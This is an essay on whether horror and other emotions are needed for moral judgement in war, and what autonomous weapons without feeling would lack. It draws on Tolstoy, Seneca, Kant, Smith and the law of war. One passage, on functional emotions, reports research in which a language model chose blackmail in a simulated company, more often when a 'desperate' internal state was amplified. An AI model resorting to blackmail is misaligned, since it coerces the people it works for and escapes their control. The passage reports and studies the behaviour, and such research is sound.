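# Human feeling and moral judgement in war, and what machines without feeling would lack

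## What the question asks

Horror at a killing has led some people to refuse an order, or to step between a killer and a victim. Other people have killed in a rage, and some have gone on killing even though it sickened them. The question is what these feelings contribute to moral judgement in war. Do people need horror, pity and similar feelings to recognise an atrocity and respond as they should? Could an agent without them, in particular a machine, do the same? Moral philosophy, the psychology of emotion, military history and the law of war all bear on the answer, which has practical consequences now that armies use weapons that pick their own targets.

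In an invented case, a drone operator is about to approve a strike on two figures on her screen. Her commander has cleared the strike as lawful, on good evidence that both are enemy fighters. Then the picture sharpens, and she sees a boy carrying a wounded man.

To respond as she should, the operator has to do at least five things. She has to notice the harm, by recognising that a wounded man and a boy are standing where the missile would land. She has to judge that killing them would be wrong. She has to act rightly, by holding her fire. She has to do so for the right reason, because of what would happen to them. Afterwards, she has to answer for her decision, by explaining it and accepting blame if she got it wrong.

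An agent can manage some of these and fail at others. Image-recognition software could label the figures "injured person" and "child" and do nothing more. An operator could see them, judge the strike wrong and approve it anyway because her commander is standing behind her. Another could hold fire, which protects the boy, but only because she fears a court martial. A commander who never looked at the screen can still answer for the strike before an inquiry. The question of whether a machine could respond to atrocity as it should is therefore five separate questions.

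### Sensibility, atrocity and horror

Sensibility is the capacity to be moved by what happens to others, whether to horror, pity, shame, remorse or anger. Strong sensibility does not by itself make a person good. Anger is included, despite the harm it has done in war, because it too can be a way of caring about what one person did to another.

An atrocity is grave, wrongful harm that someone deliberately does to people who are defenceless or entitled to protection. If the operator had fired a minute earlier, without knowing about the boy, his death would have been terrible but not an atrocity. If she fires now, when she can plainly see them both, his death will be much closer to one.

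Horror is recoil from something done to a person, with the feeling that it must not be done or borne. Psychologists had hardly studied horror outside fiction before *Awe or horror*, in which Taylor and Uchida asked American adults to recall a time when they had felt either awe or horror. In the 188 accounts they kept, people in the horror group were more likely to think another person had a part in what happened. They also rated the event as less fair and less certain, and themselves as less in control. Taylor and Uchida explain horror as a response to harm too extreme to fit what a person had thought possible. Most people can imagine hitting someone, but a parent who starves a child as a punishment contradicts their idea of what a parent is.

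The evidence for this explanation is limited. The instructions had already defined horror to participants as a response to harm that they could not fully understand, and this first study compared horror only with awe, so it cannot show how horror differs from disgust or fear. But if the explanation is right, soldiers' horror should fade as the things they see every week stop being unthinkable, even though the wrong is as great as before.

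Feelings related to horror differ from it in what they are about and what they prompt people to do, and the operator could feel all of them at once.

| Emotion | What it is about | What it prompts | In the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | Something done to a person that seems unbearable or impossible | Recoil and stopping, sometimes freezing | She cannot do this to them |
| Disgust | Something foul or contaminating | Pushing away, keeping a distance | She wants the wound off her screen |
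| Fear | Danger, usually to oneself | Escape, caution | She dreads an inquiry, or an attack on her own side |
| Pity | Another's suffering | Help | She wants a medic to reach the man |
| Anger | A wrong or a slight, and whoever did it | Confrontation, punishment | She wants to hit back at whoever sent a boy there |

Some of these feelings could push her towards firing. Disgust might make her want to get it over with, and anger at the enemy commander might make the strike look deserved. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) describe anger as increasing both the drive to confront and the sensitivity to broken norms, so anger can make someone quicker to notice a wrong and also more likely to commit one.

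The effect of horror on behaviour is less settled than the table suggests. Some psychologists describe horror as helpless staring, with no urge to act. But Taylor and Uchida's horror group reported giving less attention to the event than the awe group did, which sounds more like looking away. The consequences of freezing depend on the situation. The strike needs the operator's approval, so it does not happen if she freezes, but a bystander who freezes while a man bleeds has failed him.

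Moral perception is seeing that something is wrong in a situation without inferring it from a principle. The operator may simply see that attacking a wounded man is wrong, without reasoning from the rule that one must never attack the wounded. In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner describe a strong form of the idea, on which perceptual experience picks up moral features much as it picks up shapes and colours. One of the objections listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* is that it is unclear whether wrongness has a look in the way that a boy does. The definition leaves open whether this kind of seeing is itself an emotion.

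### Three claims about dependence

People who say that responding rightly to atrocity depends on feeling may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The causal claim is that feeling makes people respond well. For example, horror leads the operator to hold fire where a calmer colleague would have approved the strike. The claim is about what tends to happen, so one soldier who felt sick and fired anyway does not refute it, and neither does one who felt nothing and refused. It would count against the claim if people with less feeling noticed, refused and helped as often as people with more. Even if the claim is true, it applies only to people. Drill or fear of punishment might produce the same response in another soldier, and something else might produce it in a machine.

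The knowledge claim is that feeling is how people know what is wrong. In *Moral Experience*, Hutton defends a version in which moral experiences are emotions. He tries to explain away apparent cases of moral experience without emotion, because they threaten the claim. A counterexample would be someone who came to know that something was wrong without feeling anything and without relying on the verdict of people who did. The second condition matters for machines, because a system trained on human writing may owe every correct verdict it gives to the people who produced that writing.

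The constitutive claim is that feeling is part of responding well. It goes back to Aristotle, whose standard *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) gives as feeling the right things, toward the right objects, at the right times and in the right way. By that standard, if an operator spares the boy but feels no more about it than about a parking rule, her response lacks something even if her conduct is good. Counting lives can't test this claim, because the boy lives either way. An opponent has to describe a response without feeling in which, on reflection, nothing is missing, while a defender has to say what is missing and whom it matters to, including whether the operator's coldness wrongs the boy or only makes her a poorer person. The philosophers Constantinescu and Crisp, whom Zare cites, argue that a robot cannot literally be virtuous, partly because it lacks right feeling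 and also because it lacks choice and practical wisdom.

These three claims don't match the way philosophers usually divide the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes three views: that moral thoughts are fundamentally sentimental, that moral facts are related to people's sentimental responses, and that emotions are the primary source of moral knowledge. Only the last is among the claims here. One can work through much of the operator's case without deciding what moral thoughts and moral facts consist of.

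If only the causal claim is true, a machine's lack of horror leaves engineers with the problem of finding something else that has the same effects. If the constitutive claim is true, nothing can substitute for horror, and whether a machine could ever qualify depends on what counts as having the emotion.

### Felt and functional emotion

"A machine lacks horror" can mean that the machine feels nothing, or that nothing in it does what horror does in a person.

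An emotion is felt if there is something it is like to have it. Philosophers call this subjective experience phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from merely having information available for reasoning. A functional emotion is an internal state that affects attention and action as an emotion does, whether or not the system feels anything. In a targeting system, functional horror would direct processing towards the boy, interrupt the strike and rule out options that the system had been weighing. A simple rule to abort whenever the camera detects a child would be much less than functional horror, because it has only one trigger and one effect.

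The two kinds of emotion call for different evidence. Evidence of feeling, as Zare sets it out, consists of first-person reports and indicators that depend on some theory of consciousness. To test for function, an experimenter can change the state and observe the effect on behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call each resulting pattern an emotion vector. They added these vectors to the model's activity while it chose between pairs of tasks. On a scale where being trusted with something important scored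 2465 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583, adding the "hostile" vector lowered a task's score by 303 points on average, and adding the "blissful" vector raised it by 212.

In another of their experiments, which Goldenberg and Gross recount, the model had a chance to commit blackmail in a simulated company and did so in 22% of runs. When the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", the rate rose to 72%, and the opposite change reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states functional emotions and stress that the results do not imply that the model feels anything.

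Goldenberg and Gross object that even calling a model's emotions "functional" goes too far. Fear in a person narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the episode lasts. By contrast, they argue, a language model's computation has the same structure at every step, and an emotion vector shifts the output as any other piece of context would. They would grant emotions to a language model that showed a sustained reorganisation of processing, even without a body or conscious feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting internal state of emotion in the model, but point out that it can keep track of emotions by drawing on earlier parts of a conversation. Zare takes a middle position, considering the interventions strong evidence that the states cause behaviour but weak evidence that they play the whole part of an emotion. The experiments do show that internal states tied to emotion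 concepts can make a model behave better or worse, so it would be wrong to assume that a machine without feelings has nothing in place of emotions.

The causal claim requires only functional emotion, unless the feeling of horror has some effect that no unfelt state could have. The constitutive claim, as most of its defenders understand it, requires felt emotion. Whether the knowledge claim also requires it depends on how its defenders think horror reveals a wrong. An unfelt state might do as well if horror reveals the wrong by directing attention to the right things, but not if horror reveals it through how it feels.

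### The rules the operator works under

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, which include calling off a strike once it becomes clear that it would break the rules. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also forbids attacks on people who clearly show an intention to surrender or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

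Under these rules, the commander's clearance in the invented case may no longer be valid. If the man's wounds have put him out of the fight, and the boy is a civilian who is helping him, neither is a lawful target and the operator must stop. If the man is still firing his rifle and the boy is fighting alongside him, the strike may be lawful. But the law of war does not require it. That law consists largely of limits on what an attacker may do, and it contains no duty to kill a lawful target, though an order may impose one. The operator can hold her fire without breaking the law of war, and the choice to spare a lawful target has become part of the argument over autonomous weapons.

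The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile of a target, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. It does not have to use artificial intelligence. The definition covers mines and some of the defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles, but not weapons that only navigate by themselves or software that advises a human decision-maker.

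The operator is therefore not using an autonomous weapon, even if software found the two figures for her, because the strike waits for her approval. Without that step, the boy would come into view after the last human decision, and whoever launched the weapon would have had to foresee him or someone like him. The ICRC regards such foresight as especially hard when the targets are people, whose status and protection can change quickly before a strike. It also holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgement about the particular context. That is a legal position from an organisation campaigning for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, and it concerns judgement, which may or may not need feeling. The ICRC also states categorically that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

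### What the evidence can reach

Philosophical argument is the main way to test the constitutive claim, since the dispute is over what a good response includes rather than how often one occurs. Argument can also challenge the knowledge claim, through cases of people who seem to know that an act is wrong without feeling any emotion about it. It cannot show that horror makes soldiers more likely to refuse.

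Testimony from people who killed, refused or watched can show, for example, that a person can refuse without feeling horror, or feel horror and still not refuse. A single credible account of someone refusing without horror would refute the extreme view that nobody refuses unless horrified. But testimony is poor evidence of how common such cases are, because witnesses remember selectively and have reasons to present themselves well, and many who took part never spoke.

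Testing the causal claim calls for comparing groups, as experiments do. But these experiments are far removed from war. Researchers cannot stage an atrocity, so participants recall something, read a story or press a button in a laboratory. Another option is to study people whose emotional responses have been reduced by illness or injury and compare them with other people. This comparison also bears on the knowledge claim, though someone who lost feeling late in life may still rely on what they learned while they had it.

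Researchers can turn one of a machine's internal states up or down and run the same situation again, which nobody can do with a soldier. This makes tests of machines useful for examining the causal claim, at least for functional emotion. For the knowledge claim, the tests face the problem of borrowed verdicts. A machine that passes has shown that it can notice a harm, call it wrong and, inside the test, refrain from causing it. It is much harder to establish why the machine refrained, and a correct answer in a test does not mean that it can be held accountable for a death.

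## The case that horror shows people what is wrong

As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed in progress and thought that killing a criminal was sometimes a justified means to it. Then he watched an execution in Paris. In *A Confession*, he describes seeing the head part from the body and hearing them thump into the box. He understood, "not just with my intellect but with my whole being", that no theory of progress could justify what he had seen, and he stopped believing the theory.

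Philosophers call this a moral conversion, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that conflicts with the ones he already had. Hutton argues in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023) that horror explains Tolstoy's conversion, and that people can come to know right from wrong through emotions of this kind. The execution resembles some killings in war, because the state had authorised it and Tolstoy had a theory on which it did some good.

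### What attention can explain

Hutton is answering Vance and Werner, who hold that people's attention tends to go to the facts that make an act right or wrong, such as a wince of pain, and that a shift of attention can change a moral judgement. This view is more modest than the view that people literally perceive wrongness. Seeing a wince takes no special moral sense, but some people are much better than others at noticing one.

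Vance and Werner take an example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, in which John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. Both see her, but only Joan is really aware that she is uncomfortable, so only Joan knows to offer her seat. They also draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who compares values to colours because both are real even though they depend on how people respond to things. People agree about colours far more than about values, and McDowell's explanation is that seeing values takes skill. On his account, a good person sees what matters in a situation much as a practised birdwatcher spots a bird.

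Experiments provide evidence for the role of attention. In one study that Vance and Werner cite, people recognised words such as "victim" and "evil" more often than other words when the words appeared for about a twentieth of a second. In another, people divided money with a stranger, and on some trials the experimenters controlled whether they looked first at their own payoff or the stranger's. Under time pressure, this first look affected how generous they were. People also look away when it suits them. Participants who stood to gain by misreporting a pattern of dots gave less attention to the part of the display that would have shown them they were cheating. After choosing whom to sacrifice in an imagined emergency, people tended to avoid looking at that person.

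Toribio Mateas (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, objects that results like these are due mainly to how people think rather than how they perceive. That dispute hardly affects Hutton's argument, because he grants Vance and Werner nearly everything they say about attention. He agrees that attention explains why good people notice facts that others miss, and that it makes them more accurate, since people in general report things more accurately when they are attending to them. He also agrees that it helps them pick out part of a scene as a situation that calls for moral judgement, before they apply any theory to it. In the drone case, trained attention would help the operator notice the boy, see that the thing hanging from his shoulder is an arm and not a rifle, and recognise that she is watching a rescue.

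### What attention leaves out

An operator could see all this and still not know that firing would be wrong. Much of what decides the question may not be visible. Hutton's own example is a coded racist remark, which sounds innocent to anyone who doesn't know its history. More seriously, a fact like "this will hurt him" entails no moral conclusion without a moral premise, such as "it is wrong to hurt the helpless". A torturer attends to winces of pain as closely as a nurse does. If inferring a moral belief always requires another moral belief, then people must have some that they did not infer from anything, and attention to non-moral facts can't supply them.

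Tolstoy did have a moral premise, his belief in progress, but it supported the execution. He already knew that a guillotine cuts off heads and that a falling head makes a noise. If a friend had raised these facts as an objection to that belief, he could fairly have replied that he had already considered them. Watching the execution should only have taught him more details about something he still approved of.

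Hutton answers that in feeling horror, Tolstoy experienced the execution as wrong. Many philosophers think that an emotion presents its object as having a certain quality. When someone is angry at a remark, the remark seems to her to be an offence, which gives her some reason to believe that it is one, though other evidence may defeat that reason. Because this reason doesn't come from her moral theory, it can conflict with it. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty at the thought of turning in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although he sincerely believes that he ought to. On Hutton's reconstruction, Tolstoy felt horror and repugnance, came to believe that the execution was inherently wrong, and gave up his earlier view because the two beliefs could not both be true.

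But Tolstoy could instead have resolved the conflict by keeping the theory and dismissing his horror as squeamishness. Hutton's argument therefore works only if the horror was good evidence as well as a strong feeling. Also, in the passage Hutton quotes, Tolstoy writes of his "whole being" and the "instincts of my own soul" but does not name an emotion, so horror is Hutton's guess, though a natural one.

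In *Moral Experience*, Hutton tries to isolate what emotion contributes by varying an imagined case from the philosopher Richard Werner (not the Werner who writes with Vance). In the case, Fred is a utilitarian, meaning he judges acts by their consequences, and he has concluded that slavery would be justified in the rare cases where it did enough good. Then he watches *Roots*, the 1977 television series about slavery, and decides that slavery is wrong and his theory is mistaken.

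Hutton then imagines Barney, who starts with Fred's views and understands the characters perfectly well, but lacks the normal capacity to respond emotionally to other people's feelings. Hutton sees no reason to expect Barney to change his mind. Wilma has ordinary feelings but reads the novel instead of watching the series, and it is easy to believe that she would change her mind as Fred did. The change of mind therefore seems to depend on the emotion and not on seeing the events. Wilma's case is also a problem for the view that people literally see wrongness, since she sees only print.

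These are predictions about invented people, and Barney differs from Fred in more than what he feels on one evening. If Barney has never had normal feelings, he may have missed much of what Fred learned while growing up. A better test would be to imagine someone with normal feelings who watches the series while numb with exhaustion. If he too became convinced that slavery was always wrong, that would count against Hutton's explanation.

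Hutton also suggests that emotion explains trained attention. An emotion draws a person's attention to its object and holds it there while she takes in more. Her initial anger may fade, for example, when she notices that the man who insulted her is smiling. This seems right, but the influence runs both ways. An experimenter made the people dividing money more or less generous by directing their gaze, which suggests that attention can come first. Hutton has to assume that a person monitors the scene to some extent before either attention or emotion begins, since otherwise the initial emotion would have nothing to respond to.

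Hutton has become more open to literal moral perception in his later work. In *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, he takes seriously the hypothesis that emotions can alter perceptual experience, so that a cruel act comes to look wrong. Emotion would still be fundamental on this account, because the perception could justify a belief only if the emotion behind it was sound.

### Other explanations of Tolstoy's conversion

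The execution may have made the facts more vivid to Tolstoy, but that alone would not explain his conclusion. He may have known that beheading was terrible only in the way that people know a distant famine is terrible, and so have underestimated it. Hutton accepts that experience sometimes works like this, for example when someone who has overlooked the suffering caused by climate change witnesses a wildfire. But vividness would only have led Tolstoy to give the harm of the execution more weight, and enough progress could still have outweighed it. He concluded instead that he should not judge such things by progress at all. Vividness is also hard to separate from horror, since a killing is vivid to people largely because it horrifies them.

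A more plausible rival explanation is that Tolstoy already partly held the new belief. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon explains Fred's case this way. He thinks Fred must have unconsciously accepted principles that contradicted his utilitarianism. Hutton calls this needlessly uncharitable, but saying that someone's moral beliefs conflict is not much of a criticism, because most people's do. Tolstoy grew up in a Christian country and had presumably heard that killing was wrong long before he heard about progress.

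The weakness of Sturgeon's explanation is that anyone can apply it to any conversion, since a belief that nobody can detect until it surfaces is very hard to rule out. It also does not explain why the old belief prevailed on that day. Horror may well be the reason, but then it only brought back something Tolstoy had learned in another way, and defenders of the knowledge claim would need a different example.

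It is also possible that Tolstoy learned nothing and only his attitude changed. Someone who visits an abattoir may never want meat again but still think there is nothing wrong with eating it. Tolstoy, however, took his conclusion to be true and rejected a theory incompatible with it. That will not persuade philosophers who think that moral beliefs are a kind of attitude and that there are no moral facts for them to match. Hutton sets aside the versions of this view that rule out moral knowledge, so he is arguing with people who already believe in such knowledge but disagree about its source. Even they have to accept that the execution was wrong before they can say that Tolstoy learned this. A supporter of capital punishment could accept the whole psychological account and still conclude that Tolstoy's horror misled him.

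### Misplaced and missing horror

People also feel horror at things that are harmless or good. A medical student who watches a surgeon saw through a leg may feel that it must not go on, even though the operation is saving the patient's life. An execution and an amputation share some sights and sounds, and perhaps Tolstoy was horrified by the blood rather than the wrong. If so, he might have kept his theory if the prisoners had been killed by a cleaner method, even though they would still have died.

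In *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* (2025), Hutton concedes that bias distorts people's emotions, and that hangovers and irritating noises probably do too. He argues that people can still rely on their emotions if they learn to notice warning signs, such as embarrassment about the emotion, a sense of doubt, or a mood with no intelligible cause, like waking up irritable. A careful person who notices one of these signs suspends judgement.

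Hutton's draft of the paper includes a worked example about an imaginary woman called Amina. Of every thousand moral emotions she has, 800 fit their object and 200 do not. She feels uneasy about 160 of the 200 that do not fit and 40 of the 800 that do. If she believes all her emotions, she is right 80% of the time. If she suspends judgement whenever she feels uneasy, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so she is right 95% of the time. If she also heeds her feelings of doubt, the figure rises to almost 99%.

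The numbers are assumed, and the method works only for someone who usually feels uneasy about the right things. Hutton says nothing guarantees this. The medical student has better evidence than unease, because she knows what the surgeon is doing and why. That knowledge lets her distinguish an amputation from a maiming, while her horror only gives her a reason to check.

The philosopher Michael Brady takes a similar view of emotions in general, arguing that an emotion prompts a search for reasons but cannot replace them. If someone asks the operator how she knows that there is a boy on the screen, she can answer that she sees him, but if someone asks why she is horrified, she has to give a reason, such as "the man is wounded and the boy is carrying him". Those facts already seem to justify holding her fire, so it is unclear what the horror adds.

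Some philosophers reject the contrast between emotion and perception on which this objection relies. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* (Mitchell, 2017) defends the view that emotions can be reasons for belief. It responds to the argument that they cannot, because one can always ask why someone feels as she does. Hutton can also point again to the gap between facts and moral conclusions, since a person could say that the man is wounded and then shrug. He cites the philosopher Robert Cowan's proposal that an emotion adds its own support for a belief, provided that the facts behind the emotion are right. On this proposal, the operator's horror supports the belief that, given the facts, she must not fire, but only if the boy is really there and not a shadow.

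Brady's account still fits better with what the operator owes other people. Her commander doesn't share her horror, and an inquiry would ask her for facts. But searching for reasons takes time, and she may have only a few seconds. If horror makes her hesitate long enough to look again, it is useful even if the justification comes entirely from the reasons she then finds.

The objection from upbringing is harder to answer. Hutton's own example is people who grow up in a homophobic society and feel indignant when gay couples show affection in public. McDowell, too, thinks that people learn to spot values through the training of their feelings, and feelings can be trained badly. An army does this when it teaches recruits to think of the enemy as vermin. Hutton's warning signs may be of little help to someone trained this way, because the training has also shaped his sense of unease, and he is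 not embarrassed by his contempt if everyone he knows shares it.

Another of Hutton's cases suggests how such a person might improve. Pius condemns couples who live together outside marriage. He becomes friends with the couple next door and greatly admires them, then discovers that they are unmarried because one of them cannot get a divorce. He can't bring himself to condemn them, and he gives up his old rule. His affection corrects a judgement he had reached without it. But soldiers seldom get to know the people they are fighting the way Pius knew his neighbours.

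In war, it may be a greater problem that people feel no horror when they should. Hutton's method helps people discount emotions they shouldn't trust, but it can't supply emotions they should have felt. Amina's thousand emotions leave out the times when someone suffered and she felt nothing. In an experiment that Vance and Werner report, researchers sorted people into groups called Giants and Titans and had them share out money. Participants were less generous to members of the other group and attended to them less. The experiment measured attention and money, not horror, and the stakes were trivial. But if a label like that affects whom people attend to, nationality and months of fighting could plausibly affect it much more. A soldier who feels nothing at the sight of a dead foreign family has no emotion to examine, and may take his calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A rule that protects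 all civilians would at least cover the ones he doesn't care about.

### What would follow if the argument is sound

If Hutton is right, people can learn that an act is wrong by being horrified at it, even when they hold a theory that permits it. A soldier's horror at an order would then be evidence that the order was wrong, and his officers would be mistaken to dismiss it as weakness. He might still obey. Some killers felt revulsion and carried on, and they may have known that they were doing wrong.

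It also would not follow that people can learn such things only through horror. Hutton himself says that people who lack normal emotional empathy can know that harming animals is wrong, by reasoning or because others have told them. He also discusses an imagined teacher, Mr. Jaded, who has taught for so long that he recognises rudeness instantly and feels nothing about it. Hutton suggests that Mr. Jaded may have emotions too subtle for him to notice, may be applying principles he cannot put into words, or may be comparing each new case with cases that used to annoy him. Hutton objected to Sturgeon's appeal to hidden principles, but he appeals to them himself in the second of these explanations. He does have a reason for treating the two cases differently, since Fred can state his principles and they don't support his new belief.

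If Mr. Jaded is applying principles or making comparisons, he still has what he learned through feeling, even though he has lost the feeling. An experienced war surgeon might recognise an atrocity in the same way. People can also pass on what they have learned. A reader of *A Confession* who takes Tolstoy's word that the execution was wrong can acquire the belief without the horror, and so might a machine trained on human writing. But if Hutton is right, Tolstoy himself had to feel horror to learn that the execution was wrong. Kant and the Stoics would deny this, because they thought reason could teach the same thing.

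## The case that a right response does not need feeling

In *On Anger*, the Roman Stoic Seneca considers what a good man will do if he sees someone attack his father. Seneca says the man will defend his father, or avenge him if he is already dead, but will not get angry. He will act because he ought to, not because he is in pain.

Seneca argues against followers of Aristotle, who thought a soldier needs some anger to fight well. He says that anger makes fighters careless, and that gladiators rely on skill and expose themselves when they lose their tempers. His worst example is the Roman commander Gnaeus Piso. When a soldier came back from leave without his companion, Piso sentenced him to death, assuming he had murdered the man. The soldier was already stretching out his neck when the missing man appeared. The centurion in charge stopped the execution and took both men to Piso, who flew into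 a rage and had all three killed. He condemned the soldier because he had already sentenced him, the centurion for disobeying an order, and the companion for causing the trouble. Seneca tells the story to show that an angry man can always find a reason to kill.

Seneca says, however, that the good son's devotion to his father will move him strongly enough without anger. He also allows that brave men turn pale before a battle, and that nobody can help flinching at a sudden shock. A flinch becomes anger only when the person accepts the thought that he has been wronged and should strike back. On this account, the drone operator's stomach may lurch when she sees the boy, as long as she then decides by judgement. Seneca treats pity the same way in *On Mercy*, where the wise man gives a shipwrecked man his hand without sharing the man's distress.

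If Seneca is right, a person can act well, and for the right reason, without anger or pity. He says little about how a person notices that a response is needed, since the son in his example can hardly miss an attack on his father. He is also describing an ideal of wisdom that the Stoics thought hardly anyone had ever reached, so the example is poor evidence about what ordinary soldiers could do.

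### Duty without sympathy

Kant was more interested in why people help. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who has always enjoyed making others happy, until grief clouds his mind and their troubles no longer move him. The man helps someone anyway, because it is his duty, and Kant says his help now has true moral worth for the first time. His earlier kindness deserved praise and encouragement, but it depended on what he happened to enjoy. In the same way, an operator who spares the boy because he looks like her nephew has done the right thing partly by luck, because she might have fired if he had looked different.

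In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that people have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion. They should seek out the places where poor people live, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. He thinks nature gave people these feelings to achieve what the thought of duty alone might not. He also says that a human being with no moral feeling, who could take no pleasure in doing his duty and feel no displeasure at breaking it, would be morally dead.

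Kant thought that a perfectly rational being, such as God, would act rightly without needing a feeling to overcome temptation. Human beings need such a feeling because they have desires that pull them away from duty. A machine fits neither description well. It has no fear or greed to overcome, but nobody has shown that it has the kind of reason that Kant thought could move an agent by itself.

### Feelings that are too faint or too narrow

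Adam Smith gives a different argument in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759. He imagines a humane man in Europe who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up all of China. The man says how sorry he is, reflects on the uncertainty of life and goes back to his business. If he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. Yet he would never agree to let a hundred million strangers die to save the finger. Smith argues that sympathy too weak to keep the man awake can hardly be strong enough to overcome his self-love. He concludes that what stops the man is reason, principle and conscience, which he calls "the man within". The man imagines how an impartial judge would see him and recognises that he is only one person among many.

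This matters in war because most people who decide about killing never see the victims. The operator can see the boy on her screen, but the officer who drew up the target list cannot. Smith's explanation suggests how that officer could still refuse to put the boy in danger.

Smith still gives feeling a role, though. He writes that "human nature startles with horror" at the idea of trading all those lives for a finger. He also describes what restrains the man as a love of what is honourable and noble, which is stronger than his love for his neighbour. So when his love for his neighbour is too faint to restrain him, another feeling does, and it concerns his own conduct more than the victims. In the example, this feeling keeps him from doing harm, but it does not make him lie awake over the earthquake or send help.

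The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that fellow feeling can also make judgement worse. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he uses "empathy" to mean feeling what one believes another person is feeling, and he compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment by C. Daniel Batson and colleagues, who told participants about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. Those asked to imagine Sheri's feelings were much more likely to do so than those asked to stay objective. Bloom also argues that empathy with the victims of an attack can make people support violence against those they hold responsible. He prefers "rational compassion", which means caring about others' welfare without sharing their feelings, and reasoning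 about how to help them.

Bloom's argument is mainly about judging, especially when people's interests compete. If the operator empathises with the boy, she may forget the village that the wounded man was shelling an hour ago. But horror differs from empathy, because she can be horrified at a plan to kill an unconscious man, who has no feelings for her to share. Horror may have some of empathy's faults, because it also tends to fix on a particular person whom someone can see, but Sheri's case does not show that it does. Focusing on one person can also be useful when people are ignoring a child altogether, because ignoring her is not impartial.

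Each of these writers removes a feeling from someone who still has others. Seneca's son loves his father, Kant's grieving man respects his duty, Smith's European cares about being honourable, and Bloom wants people to be compassionate. None of the writers shows that an agent could respond well if it had never felt anything.

### What an agent that feels nothing might lack

In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons that were meant to hold however good the technology became. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), the first is that a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if its program contained all the principles behind such judgement, and nobody could write that program because moral judgement does not reduce to a list of principles. The philosophers draw on McDowell, who thinks that any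 set of moral rules will sometimes give an answer that strikes people as wrong. For example, a rule against firing at anyone who carries a wounded person would protect the boy, but also an attacker who fired with one hand while dragging a casualty with the other.

This objection is about judgement, and only partly about feeling. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser leave open what judgement needs besides rules. It might be conscious experience or practical wisdom, and they think a programmed machine could have neither. But Philosophical Disquisitions points out that programmers do not have to write the principles themselves. They can have a machine work out its own from many examples, or perhaps one day copy a human brain in silicon. Engineers already build language models the first way, without writing out a complete moral code for them. Learning from examples does not guarantee good judgement,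 but it undermines the claim that a machine must rely on rules that someone has written down.

The second objection is about acting for the right reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army because he hates the people his country is fighting. He obeys the law of war and kills only lawful targets. Many people would still object to sending him, even if a decent soldier would have killed the same enemies. The three philosophers think an autonomous weapon has a related fault, because it does not act for any reason. Some philosophers think acting for a reason means acting on a belief and a desire, while others think it means taking some fact to count in favour of an act. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that a machine can do neither.

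*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers do not always act for the right reason. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. This seems a good reply to the example of the racist, since his hatred is what disturbs people and the weapon has none. It is less convincing as a general defence of such weapons, because a commander who hates the enemy can still use them, and they will not refuse his orders as a soldier might.

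How much the right reason matters also depends on how many more mistakes come with it. Philosophical Disquisitions describes an imaginary soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene. A machine with no moral reasons picks the wrong target 5% of the time. In 1,000 strikes, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. The figures are invented, but it would be hard to justify the 150 extra wrong strikes to the victims' families by saying that the soldier meant well. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough improvement could outweigh their objection. Their objection is therefore that something is missing from the machine's response even when it hits the right targets, which is a version of the constitutive claim.

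*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes an objection from Rodogno, who holds that people grasp what "morally wrong" means only if they have mastered when certain emotions are called for. He compares someone without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could sort red things from blue things and draw many correct conclusions about them, but Rodogno thinks she would miss the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how the colours look. His claim goes further than Hutton's argument that horror can be evidence that an act is wrong. On Rodogno's view, an agent that has never had such emotions would not fully understand its own moral judgements.

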